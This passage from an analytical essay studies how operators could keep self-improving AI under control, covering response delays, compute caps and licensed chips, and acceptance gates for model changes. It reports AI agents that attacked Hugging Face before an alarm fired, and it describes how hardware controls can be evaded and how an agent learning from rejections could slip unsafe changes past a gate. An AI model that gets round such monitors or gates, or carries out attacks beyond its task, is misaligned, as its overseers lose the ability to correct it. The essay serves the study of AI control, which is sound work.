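Here k is the strength of the correction. Without a delay, any k above r makes the excess shrink. With a delay, k can also be too large. If it is, the operator keeps cutting after the excess has disappeared, pushes the system below plan, then overcorrects the other way, and the swings get larger. No value of k works unless rτ is below 1.

The upper limit on k is the value at which the swings neither grow nor fade. For a steady oscillation of frequency ω, the equation requires r = k cos(ωτ) and ω = k sin(ωτ). Dividing the second by the first gives

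tan(ωτ)/(ωτ) = 1/(rτ).

The tangent of an angle between zero and a right angle is always larger than the angle itself, so this equation has a solution in that range only when rτ is below 1. As rτ rises towards 1, ωτ shrinks to zero and the upper limit on k falls to r, which is also the lower limit.

If the response is delayed by nine days and the excess doubles every 100 days, any response strength from just above r to about 24 times r works. If the excess doubles every 12.5 days, the upper limit falls to 2.5 times r. At a doubling time of 6.9 days, the limit is 1.17 times r, so the operator would have to choose the strength almost exactly, and at 6.2 days no strength works.

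In the p = 2 example, an excess grows at twice the percentage rate of capability itself, because a system that is ahead also improves faster. With a nine-day delay, rτ reaches 1 on day 182, when capability is about 11. From then on proportional corrections no longer work, although a full stop would still be in time for another nine days.

More elaborate corrections can tolerate longer delays. If the operator also uses the trend of the excess, the limit on rτ rises from 1 to 2. A controller that calculates today's excess from an exact model of the growth can in principle tolerate even longer delays, but the operator would have to know the growth equation, and any error in the estimated rate compounds over the delay.

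The data-rate theorem, which the control theorists Girish Nair and Robin Evans proved for a broad class of noisy linear systems in 2004, sets a minimum on how much information the feedback must carry. When an excess grows by itself, any uncertainty about its size doubles each time the excess does. One bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can at best halve that uncertainty, so the operator needs more than one bit per doubling to keep the excess bounded. For an excess that doubles every 100 days, that is about a hundredth of a bit a day. In the p = 2 example, the requirement is only about three bits a minute even one minute before the blow-up. In practice, the theorem rules out almost nothing except a test that has reached its ceiling, which supplies no bits because its result is the same whatever the capability.

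In "Respect the Unstable", a lecture given in 1989 and published in 2003, the engineer Gunter Stein argued that with real actuators, feedback can stabilise an unstable system only near its intended state. Actuators are the parts that carry out a correction, and they have a maximum force and speed. Suppose an operator can remove at most half a unit of excess a day, while the excess grows at 5 per cent a day. Above 10 units, the excess grows faster than the operator can remove it. If the correction arrives nine days late, the excess grows by 57 per cent before then, so an excess above 6.4 units at the start of the delay will have passed 10 by the end. Stein also showed that feedback which suppresses disturbances at some frequencies amplifies them at others. The amplification is worse when the system is more unstable or the actuator is slower. His examples included unstable aircraft and the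 Chernobyl reactor.

At an AI laboratory, delay is likely to be the first thing that prevents an operator from keeping control. Even a crude alarm gives the operator enough information to order a shutdown, and cutting a computer's power stops its research wherever the operator can do so. In July, OpenAI's responders had the means to stop the runs and began using them within six hours of the alarm, but more than eight days had passed before the alarm came. Limits on the operator's power to intervene would matter more if copies of the system were running where the operator could not reach them. The version that OpenAI found and shut down only on 29 July is a mild example, since the company controlled it throughout.

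### How far the linear results apply to AI

The condition on rτ holds for small departures from a plan when r is known and constant. Nobody has measured r for a research programme, and in the accelerating case it is not constant. The equation also describes something that moves away from its plan unless a correction keeps opposing it, like a broomstick balanced on a hand. A laboratory is different because capability stays where it is if the operator switches off the computers. The condition therefore limits an operator who wants to steer a running system, while one who wants to stop it only has to finish shutting it down in time.

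The development cycle in Burtsev's model is also a delay, but it helps the operator because small leads cannot grow faster than ln R divided by the cycle length. Given the condition on rτ, this means corrections can work whenever the response time is shorter than the cycle length divided by ln R. With R at 2 and a six-month cycle, the operator could take about 260 days to respond. If AI shortened the cycle to six days, the limit would fall to 8.7 days, and a nine-day response might be too slow.

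If the development cycle has a fixed length, capability in this model always stays finite, because the feedback at each moment depends on capability one cycle earlier, which was finite. The 200-day example therefore needs development cycles that shrink along with the doubling times. The last rows of the table would require a laboratory to build, test and deploy a new system within days, and later within hours. An operator can track the length of its development cycle much more easily than it can estimate p, and a response time that is adequate today becomes inadequate as the cycle shrinks towards it.

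### Faster stops and harmless growth

The nine days come from a process in which people made the decisions, and a machine can stop another machine much faster. An automatic trip, which halts a system as soon as a reading crosses a set level, removes most of the time for diagnosis and decision. If the alert of 27 June had triggered one, the test would have stopped two weeks before the attack. OpenAI has since moved part of the way toward automatic stopping. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a concern, and it expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Doubt should now lead to a pause, rather than to the run continuing as it did on 27 June. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that judgement already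 knowing what to look for.

This works well against slow decisions but poorly against slow detection, because a trip needs a reading that changes early. Unusual network activity can provide one within minutes, but a rise in capability shows up only when somebody runs a test that can still measure it. The operator also has to choose the trip level in advance. A trip set at 9.4 on the assumption of exponential growth would act too late if p were 2 and the rest of the response still took nine days. Staff will have a reason to raise the level if it is so low that false alarms keep interrupting expensive training.

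Another objection is that growth in capability is not yet harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a gap between what AI systems can do and what developers, governments and institutions can control. It points out that a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate, since the safeguards may still have a margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. This objection fairly limits what the overshoot calculation can show, because a system that goes from 16 to 57 during a response may do no damage if it stays isolated. But the operator would have tested the isolation against a system at 16 or below, and those tests are weak evidence that it would contain one at 57.

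Delay can do harm even when capability does not grow. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) found that models in which each error temporarily changes the chance of another predicted coding agents' errors in new cases better than models that ignored past errors. The evidence is preliminary, because the labels were provisional and the coding sessions used for testing contained only 52 errors. They then calculated when a person should take over from an agent, assuming the person sees each error promptly. They note that if detection is late, errors can accumulate before the takeover. In July, the alarm that led OpenAI to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face went off six days after the attack had ended.

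## What a cap on computing power can hold back

A compute cap is in force before anything goes wrong, so it works even if nobody raises an alarm. If it slows growth, taking nine days to respond also does less damage. How much it slows growth depends on which machines it covers and on how much progress comes from computing power rather than better methods.

### How operators can throttle computing power

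Cloud companies already use job quotas. A scheduler, the program that assigns work to chips, refuses jobs beyond a customer's allowance, and the company can reduce the allowance or suspend the account. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates this control as deployable now, but notes that customers can escape it by moving to a less regulated country or running their own chips. If the quota applies only to AI training, the company must also be able to recognise training. Classifiers that use power draw and network traffic have recognised it with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their jobs.

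A data-centre operator can also limit electricity use, since many chips can lower their clock speed while running. But the same power limit allows more computation if the operator installs chips that do more work per joule.

Limits on the links between chips are meant to restrict large training runs, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results. One proposal that Ansari describes would keep traffic outside an authorised group of chips below 1 gigabyte a second. RAND, an American research organisation, has proposed a similar scheme called Fixed Set. No chip has such a limit built in. New training methods also need much less communication, and start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds.

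The most ambitious proposals involve chips that need a renewable licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version in which each chip counts its operations and slows down or stops when it reaches a set limit. In RAND's version, as Ansari reports it, a chip with an expired licence keeps 1 per cent of its performance. The chip doesn't need a network connection, because an official can deliver a new licence on a disk.

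If the authority refuses to renew a licence, each chip keeps running until it has used up the rest of its budget, which can take 30 days with a 30-day budget. In the 200-day example, the authority would have to refuse by day 170, when capability is still below 7. Shorter budgets reduce this delay but make a late renewal more likely to interrupt legitimate work. In *Resourced Authority* (2026), a governing body signs a licence once per generation of models, while a meter on the chip checks every run against the budget without contacting anyone. Whoever holds the signing key then controls the chips.

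The meter also has to keep working when the chip's owner tries to remove it. One design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry that stops working when the licence runs out. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. A thief would have to defeat many blocks, but each one is exposed on the chip's surface.

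*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a different design, called FlexHEG, which seals the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. This "guarantee processor" sits between the chip and the outside world, monitors all data passing between them, and can enforce rules about it. One enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of blocks, but it is a single point of failure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that any rule involving time needs a reliable clock, because an owner who could stop the clock could keep a licence from expiring.

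The H100 chip already contains counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and the chip's built-in software (firmware) can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop proper metering, and that widespread deployment would take another 4 years.

Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested a finer control, a set of throttles on the chip's memory system, but only in simulation on a model of an older Nvidia chip. A language model first reads the prompt, then writes the answer. Cutting a shared cache to an eighth of its size slowed the reading phase by 80 per cent and the writing phase by 3 per cent. Making the same cache eight times slower to respond had almost exactly the reverse effect, slowing writing sharply and reading very little.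 An operator would therefore need both throttles to slow both phases substantially.

The slowest throttle settled within about 80,000 clock cycles, or about 57 microseconds at the chip's clock speed. The paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently because of a unit error. This time is counted only from when a valid trigger arrives. Ma and colleagues assume that nobody can alter the circuitry, and they leave detecting dangerous behaviour to other research.

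| Control | Who sets it | How fast it acts | How it can fail | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job quota | Laboratory or cloud company | When the scheduler next assigns work, or on suspension of the account | Customers split the work among providers or buy chips | In use |
| Power limit | Data-centre operator | While the chips are running | More efficient chips do more work with the same power | Basic tools exist |
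| Link limit | Chip maker or data-centre operator | Continuously | Training methods that need little communication | Proposal, though operators could limit cluster size sooner |
| Renewable licence | Holder of the signing key | When the current budget or term runs out | Tampering, a stolen key, older chips without meters | Proposal |
| Memory throttle | Whoever controls the trigger | Microseconds after the trigger | The trigger never comes, or someone blocks it | Simulation |

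### What a cap bounds

Suppose a laboratory may use at most 2,000 H100 chips, each of which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the count includes every chip the laboratory uses, and no chip exceeds its rated speed, the laboratory can perform at most about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations in any week. This is a proper guarantee because it specifies the assumptions, the outcome and the time period.

A cap on computing power doesn't limit the total number of operations over a longer period. At full speed, the same chips would take 58 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training computation above which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A cap on total operations would close that gap, but only if someone counts them reliably.

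Neither kind of cap sets an upper limit on capability, because capability also depends on algorithmic efficiency. If a better training method reaches the same result with a third of the operations, 2,000 chips can do what 6,000 did before. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about 3 each year.

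Now cut a laboratory's computing power tenfold. If efficiency rises g times a year, it makes up for the cut after t years, where gᵗ = 10, so

t = ln 10 / ln g.

Making up a tenfold cut takes 2.1 years if g is 3, 1.3 years if g is 6, and one year if g is 10, which is among the published estimates. A hundredfold cut takes only twice as long to make up.

The cap sets the laboratory back by more than those 2.1 years suggest, because its training compute would otherwise have kept growing. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, their product, effective computing power, grows twelvefold a year without a cap and only threefold under a fixed one. After 2.1 years, the capped laboratory has regained the effective computing power it had just before the cut, while an uncapped competitor that started at the same level has about 180 times as much. A cap can therefore hold a laboratory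 far behind its competitors without keeping it below any particular level of capability.

### Whether efficiency would keep rising

All of this assumes that the cap doesn't slow efficiency research. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a tight cap could slow the improvements that would otherwise make up for it. If efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale, improved half as fast, it would take 4.2 years rather than 2.1 to make up for a tenfold cut in computing power.

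Barnett examined how much computing power was needed to develop 36 past innovations in pre-training, the main phase of training a language model. All 36 went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two models whose developers published unusually detailed accounts. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware. The experiments for the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips.

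Barnett then asked which innovations could have been developed under various caps. About half would have fit under a limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and about half under a hardware cap of eight H100 chips. The 2,000-chip cap is 250 times as high as the eight-chip cap.

A cap on total operations and a cap on the number of chips exclude different discoveries. Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no operations, because they performed the same calculations more efficiently and needed only brief tests. Some of those tests needed a lot of hardware at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, so the eight-chip cap would have excluded it even though a cap on total operations would have allowed it.

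These figures may understate how much computing power innovation needs. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and later tests at full scale often use more computing power than the original work. The study also omits secret methods and everything after pre-training. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. The count also gives every innovation equal weight, so the half that a cap would have excluded could have supplied most of the gain or very little of it.

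Caps may become more restrictive over time. Among innovations that needed more than negligible computing power, the number of operations used grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If the trends continue, Barnett expects the typical innovation in 2028 to need 10²⁴ operations and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A cap around that level might then slow research noticeably.

The list can't show whether extra labour could replace missing experiments. This question matters more as AI systems take over research work, because a laboratory might soon have far more researchers than chips to test their ideas on. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the trade-off between labour and computing power from what laboratories had bought in the past.

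Their measure is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, and firms respond by using 2 per cent more computing per employee, the elasticity is 2. When it is above 1, computing and labour are substitutes, so more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output.

Whitfill and Wu collected wages, headcounts, computing prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations. They fitted two models to the same data:

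| What labour combines with | Estimated elasticity | Standard error | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing power | 2.58 | 0.34 | Strong substitutes |
| Experiments close to the size of the largest models | −0.10 | 0.18 | Near-perfect complements |

The second model accounts for realistic experiments needing more computing power as the leading models grow. Its estimated elasticity is negative, which economic theory doesn't permit, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

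If labour and computing start out equally important, and labour then increases a hundredfold while computing stays fixed, effective research effort rises about 35-fold with an elasticity of 2.58 but doesn't rise at all with an elasticity of zero. Whitfill and Wu conclude that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is plausible at the higher elasticity. At zero, it would require ideas to become easier to find so quickly that human researchers alone could cause an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible.

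The data aren't good enough to show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at most firms, so they assumed that it always equalled a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first result also depends on how computing prices are calculated. With a different method, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough to indicate complements, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar. The question was still open in October 2026, when *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) left computing power for experiments to future research.

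Even the second result doesn't show that a cap would stop efficiency research. If a cap cuts both a laboratory's training computing and its research computing tenfold, its largest models shrink too, so it can still run as many experiments as before at the scale of its largest models. Its discoveries might then be useful mainly for smaller models.

However, a cap on all computing power reduces the number of AI researchers, because they run on chips too. If AI did all the research, a tenfold cut would reduce both the number of researchers and the computing power they have for their work tenfold. In the first model, research effort would fall tenfold whatever the elasticity. Progress would probably slow by less, because large numbers of researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. If efficiency had been tripling every year and progress slowed by a factor of 3.2, making up for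 the cut would take 6.6 years instead of 2.1. It would take less time if better algorithms reduced the computing power each AI researcher needs.

### Delaying a runaway or preventing one

A cap that slows research can postpone a runaway without preventing it. In the growth equation dI/dt = a·Iᵖ, slowing all research tenfold divides a by ten and leaves p unchanged. If this happens on day 100 of the 200-day example, the remaining 100 days become 1,000, and the blow-up moves from day 200 to day 1,100. A nine-day response must then begin by the time capability reaches 222, instead of 22.

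Burtsev finds a similar result for the reproduction number R, which measures how much further improvement one small improvement produces. In his basic model, a cap slows progress and extra money or staff speeds it up, but neither changes R. In the earlier example with R at 2, a small lead took about two years to double. If a cap cuts the underlying pace of research tenfold, the same lead still doubles, but takes almost 15 years to do so.

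Jafari and colleagues appear to contradict this, because they present power caps and throttles as controls that provably rule out a runaway. Their theorem starts from the inequality

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I)·c.

Here c is a ceiling on how fast the hardware can process information, set by power, memory or bandwidth. The function Φ describes how much faster the system improves, for the same amount of processing, as its capability I increases. If Φ grows at most in proportion to I, capability can grow no faster than exponentially, so it stays finite at every date. If Φ(I) is I², the inequality allows capability to become infinite in a finite time, however small c is.

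The guarantee therefore needs both the cap and the condition on Φ that Jafari and colleagues state. The condition matters because, as they also show, capability can blow up even with resources frozen if the feedback through better algorithms has an exponent above 1.

A cap on computing power can remove the economic loop, in which revenue from capable AI buys more chips. In the framework of Jafari and colleagues, this loop adds to the exponent p. Suppose algorithms alone contribute 0.8 and the purchase of extra computing power adds 0.4. Without a cap, p is 1.2 and growth leads to a blow-up, which fixing computing power would prevent by lowering p to 0.8. If algorithms alone contribute 1.2, the same cap only postpones the blow-up.

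In Burtsev's basic model, capability doesn't affect the supply of computing power, so there is no feedback through computing power for a cap to stop. The two results are therefore compatible. To guarantee that a cap prevents blow-up, an operator would have to show that feedback through algorithms stays at or below proportional at every level of capability the system might reach. The rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues puts current feedback below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but the margin is too uncertain to support a guarantee even for today's systems.

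Burtsev also allows that computing power can affect R by strengthening the gain from better AI, letting more of that gain survive, or shortening the development cycle. The first two change R directly, while the third changes how fast an existing lead grows. In the earlier example, half of the gain reached the successor and R was 1.25. If a chip shortage kept the laboratory from testing much of its agents' work and that share fell to 35%, R would drop to about 0.88. A cap on the agents' own experiments could therefore weaken the loop more than a cap that slowed the whole laboratory equally.

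Limited hardware can also delay the use of a capability that research has already made possible. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, superintelligence needs a hundred times as much computing power as AGI, and the available supply grows by about 28 per cent a year. If the supply is eight times what AGI needs when software reaches AGI level, hardware causes no delay, and superintelligence follows about 12 years later. If the supply is only twice what AGI needs, the interval is almost 16 years. These figures are illustrative, and more efficient algorithms would reduce the computing power needed.

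### Computing power outside the cap

Every calculation so far assumes that the cap covers all the relevant hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that data-centre chips already in use will keep working for years after new ones include governance mechanisms. Ansari cites estimates that licensed chips would take five and a half to eight years to develop and deploy widely. If efficiency tripled every year over that period, matching today's capabilities would end up taking roughly 400 to 6,500 times less computing power. Hardware that regulators could safely ignore when they designed the scheme might be enough for a dangerous system by the time it took effect.

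If a limit counts only the original training run, a developer can also stay below it by moving work outside that run. Ansari lists several ways to do this, such as training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, enlarging a model after its first training run, or having a finished model use more computation on each answer.

Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. Running the model takes about two per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take eight H100s 24 years at full speed. Once someone has trained it elsewhere, the same eight chips could produce about 4,000 tokens a second at a tenth of their rated speed, enough for 80 agents writing 50 tokens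 a second each. A cap can therefore make training a model impractical while leaving enough hardware for copies of an existing one to work on better algorithms.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats training a model, training it further once it is finished, and running it as three activities that governments may need to restrict separately. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours preparing for a coordinated halt. They argue that once a dangerous model exists, limits on training matter less and governments would have to concentrate on where it runs. They see no technical obstacle to inspecting data centres, but rate on-chip controls and the monitoring of consumer computers as low in readiness, meaning that no working prototypes exist. They hope consumer computers could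 stay exempt, unless powerful models have already spread or better algorithms have made ordinary machines sufficient for dangerous AI activities.

One of Barnett and colleagues' plans, for governments that act only after serious harm has occurred, limits compute and also bans research into more efficient algorithms. They consider the ban harder to put into practice than data-centre inspections, because officials would have to define the forbidden research and might have to monitor researchers' computers.

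## Checking each improvement before it is used

Even if nobody can stop people or AI agents from discovering better algorithms, a laboratory can control whether and when a discovery is used in its next system. It can set a minimum length for the development cycle, limit the number of proposed changes, and require each one to pass a check before it is used.

### A minimum development cycle

A longer development cycle lowers the ceiling on how fast small leads can grow in Burtsev's model. The ceiling exists because an improvement speeds up research only after a full cycle of length τ, so a lead's growth rate λ satisfies

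λ + d = d·R·e^(−λτ),

where d is the rate at which leads erode as research gets harder. If R is above 1, λ is positive, so the left side is larger than d. The right side must be larger than d too, which means that R·e^(−λτ) is above 1, and therefore

λ < ln R / τ.

With R at 1.5 and a 60-day cycle, a lead cannot double in less than about 103 days. With a 30-day cycle, the minimum is about 51 days. Extra researchers or chips can lower this minimum only by shortening the cycle or raising R.

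When research is slow, the length of the minimum cycle has little effect on how fast a lead grows. If leads erode at 0.5 a year and R is 1.5, a lead takes 3.1 years to double with the 60-day cycle and 2.9 years with the 30-day one. If research ran a hundred times faster, the doubling times would be 115 and 63 days. A minimum cycle is therefore mainly a safeguard for when research has already become very fast.

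The calculation assumes that R stays fixed. If R rises from 1.5 to 2.25, ln R doubles, which has the same effect on the ceiling as halving the cycle. The result also describes only small departures from an expected path and puts no limit on the path itself. A rule that allows one new system every 60 days doesn't restrict how much better each system may be than the last.

Every change must also go through the cycle. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts self-improving systems by what they change: their prompts, their stored memories and skills, the model's parameters, or the surrounding code that runs the model. A minimum interval between training runs limits only changes to the parameters, while an agent can rewrite a prompt in seconds.

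A minimum cycle at one laboratory would also not slow a loop of improvements that runs through its competitors. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.8, and each improvement in one also produces 0.4 of an improvement in the other. Together they have an R of 1.2, although neither would amplify its gains alone. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, three developers that each start with an R below 1 but share their advances freely take 2.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. In another, where the leading laboratory starts at exactly 1 and shares little, this takes 6.1 years.

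### How a gate's errors add up

A longer cycle leaves more time for testing, but tests can still pass unsafe changes. Suppose an acceptance gate has a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly passing each unsafe change, independently of the others. After 1,000 unsafe changes have been proposed, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly the gate handles proposals. If one proposal in 50 is unsafe, a laboratory that considers 50 a day will take 1,000 days to reach 1,000 unsafe ones, while a gate that handles one a second will take about 14 hours. A limit on the number of proposals therefore supports a guarantee. If at most 100 unsafe changes reach the gate, and each has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of passing, the chance that any passes is at most 10 per cent, even if the errors are not independent. But an agent that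 learns from its rejections may produce changes that are much more likely to pass, and an error rate measured on earlier proposals would not apply to them.

To bound the risk over an unlimited number of proposals, the gate has to become stricter as it goes. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this with an error budget. For example, a total budget of 1 per cent could allow an error probability of 0.5 per cent on the first proposal and 0.25 per cent on the second, halving it for each later one. The sum never exceeds 1 per cent, so neither does the chance of ever accepting a change that fails to improve the system on the chosen test. This holds only if each test's stated error rate is correct given everything that happened before. By the tenth proposal the allowed error probability is about 0.001 per cent, so the gate must run far more trials or reject more genuine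 improvements. Wu and colleagues demonstrated the method only briefly, on a finite pool of candidates, which does not show that the error rates would hold over a long run.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can keep accepting improvements for ever while its total risk stays finite. Suppose the gate gives each change a safety score, the scores of safe and unsafe changes both follow bell curves, and safe changes score one standard deviation higher on average. Suppose also that the gate must pass no more than one unsafe change on average over a million proposals, even if every proposal is unsafe. Its error rate on unsafe changes must then be one in a million, which puts the pass mark 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe change and 3.75 above the average safe one. If all million proposals were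 safe, the gate would accept about 87 of them. A gate that accepted only changes it could prove safe, and could prove this for half of the million, would accept 500,000.

Scrivens proves a more general result for gates that classify changes by features that safe and unsafe changes share. If the permitted error rate falls as 1/nᵖ with p greater than 1 (for example, 1/n²), the expected number of accepted improvements stays finite however long the process runs. He acknowledges exceptions to the theorem. An error rate that falls slightly more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n), can allow endless improvement with finite risk, though accepted improvements would still become very rare.

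The figure of 87 depends heavily on how well the test separates safe changes from unsafe ones. If the separation were four standard deviations instead of one, the test would let through about 226,000 of every million safe changes with the same risk budget. Running 16 times as many trials per change would achieve that separation if the overlap comes from random noise. The theorem assumes that the separation stays bounded, so it does not cover a laboratory that keeps testing later changes more thoroughly. More trials don't help, however, if the harm would appear only in a situation that no trial includes.

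The risk budget is also stricter than it appears because it treats every proposal as unsafe. If only one in a thousand were unsafe, the gate could accept about 18,000 safe changes in a million proposals with the same expected number of mistakes.

Scrivens's alternative is to prove that a change is too small to make the system unsafe. Suppose a system's behaviour is 0.2 units away from the nearest unsafe behaviour, and someone has proved that behaviour shifts by at most 10 units for each unit of change in the parameters. Any change smaller than 0.02 units is then safe. Scrivens tested a gate that works this way on GPT-2, with 147,456 adjustable parameters, and it accepted 35 per cent of the safe changes. Its guarantee against accepting unsafe changes depended on an estimate of how much behaviour shifts for each unit of change. With a proven bound, the guarantee covered at most 17,408 parameters.

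Small changes also use up the margin. After a change of 0.015, the proof covers only another 0.005 in the same direction. Unless someone measures a new margin for the changed system, the system must stay within 0.02 of where it started, however many changes the gate accepts.

### What no automatic gate can decide

Some limits would remain even if tests had no random error. The oldest comes from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would stop, and then did the opposite.

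Rice's theorem extends the result to almost any question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) uses the halting problem to show that no checker can tell, for every program, whether it would harm people. If such a checker existed, it could be given a program that first runs an arbitrary program T in isolation and then does something harmful. That program does harm only if T finishes, so the checker could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

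The title claims more than the theorem proves. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a strategy that stops a program whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Never running the program would keep a laboratory safe from it, but would not count as containment under this definition. The theorem rules out a checker that blocks every harmful program and no harmless one, but leaves open whether people could lock up or switch off a superintelligent system.

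They also assume that the system can run any program on any input. They recognise that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a machine meant to solve epidemics or climate change could not work under such restrictions. That is a judgement about usefulness, and a laboratory could accept a less useful system.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for acceptance gates. They show that no gate can always reach a decision while accepting every improvement and rejecting every other change. To prove this, they construct a candidate that runs the gate on its own code. The candidate performs better than the current system if the gate rejects it and no better if the gate accepts it, so either decision is wrong. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to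 its own code in this way. The main proofs also have a version that a computer can check.

Moser and colleagues show that a gate still fails at the easier task of finding one real improvement among the proposals whenever there is one, even if it can read the code that generates them. This is because the generator can propose a candidate whose performance depends on what the gate picks. Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help if it must be right at least two-thirds of the time on every input, since a program without randomness could simulate every sequence of tosses and take the majority verdict. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to find a candidate that defeats the gate, but one still exists.

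The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a computable procedure in the paper's sense. This exclusion is not evidence that human reviewers would be more accurate.

A laboratory that cares most about safety can accept missing some good changes in order to reject every bad one. A gate that rejects everything would do this, but a more useful one accepts only changes that come with a valid proof. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a system in 2003, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. This kind of gate misses infinitely many real improvements that competitors with looser gates would accept. Its proofs also cover only the utility function its designers wrote down.

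Zhang and colleagues report that practical self-improving systems have replaced proof with statistical estimates or benchmark scores. In one design, the evaluators change along with the agents they evaluate. Most of these systems stop improving after a few rounds, so their weaker checks have rarely been applied to a long run of improvement.

### How limits make the question decidable

The impossibility results concern all possible programs, but a laboratory never has to judge them all. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of the general problem with busy beavers, tiny machines that run for as long as possible before stopping. The best one known with five internal states takes 47,176,870 steps, and when they wrote, nobody knew whether about 40 other five-state machines would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled every remaining case and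 proved that 47,176,870 is the maximum. People have therefore answered the question for this finite class of machines, even though it remains undecidable in general.

Moser and colleagues show that time limits make it possible to build an acceptance gate that always finishes, never accepts a change that fails to raise the score, and finds an improvement if there is one among the proposals it considers. A candidate scores a success only if it finishes a task within T steps. The gate considers at most B proposals, which must also arrive within a time limit. It runs each candidate for T steps and returns the first that scores higher than the current system.

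The self-referring candidate is no longer a problem. To do the opposite of what the gate decides, it would have to run the gate. That takes more than T steps, because the gate itself runs candidates for T steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores zero. The limits do not have to be fixed in advance, as long as the gate can calculate them before it starts.

This guarantee needs more assumptions if candidates interact with an environment. Moser and colleagues require a finite set of actions and observations, probabilities that the gate can calculate exactly, and a cap on the candidate's computation at each step. A test in a simulated office might meet these conditions, but deployment among real customers does not.

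*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) recommends building systems that are certain to stop. An ordinary neural network always finishes because it performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, for each input. If its inputs are L bits long, whether all its answers meet a given requirement is decidable, because someone could in principle check the answer to each of the 2ᴸ possible inputs. But with 300 bits, fewer than 40 typed characters, there are more possible inputs than atoms in the observable universe, so no computer could ever finish checking them.

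They also answer the objection that real computers have finite memory, so undecidability never strictly applies to them. Checking one computer exhaustively takes a much larger computer, and someone would then have to check that one too.

A more practical proposal is to build systems from components with proven properties, combined only in ways that preserve those properties. Melo and colleagues also describe a filter that runs a judge program on every output and replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless default. If the judge always finishes and approves the default, the system releases only outputs the judge has approved. Melo and colleagues say the main practical obstacle is defining a judge that recognises harm.

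A guarantee that a program will halt also doesn't make it safe. The harmful action in Alfonseca and colleagues' proof takes a finite time, so a program can do the damage and then halt. An agent may not stop even if the neural network inside it always does, because the agent calls the network repeatedly. It is certain to stop only if something outside the network limits the number of calls and prevents the agent from starting another one.

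### Whether a rising score means a safer system

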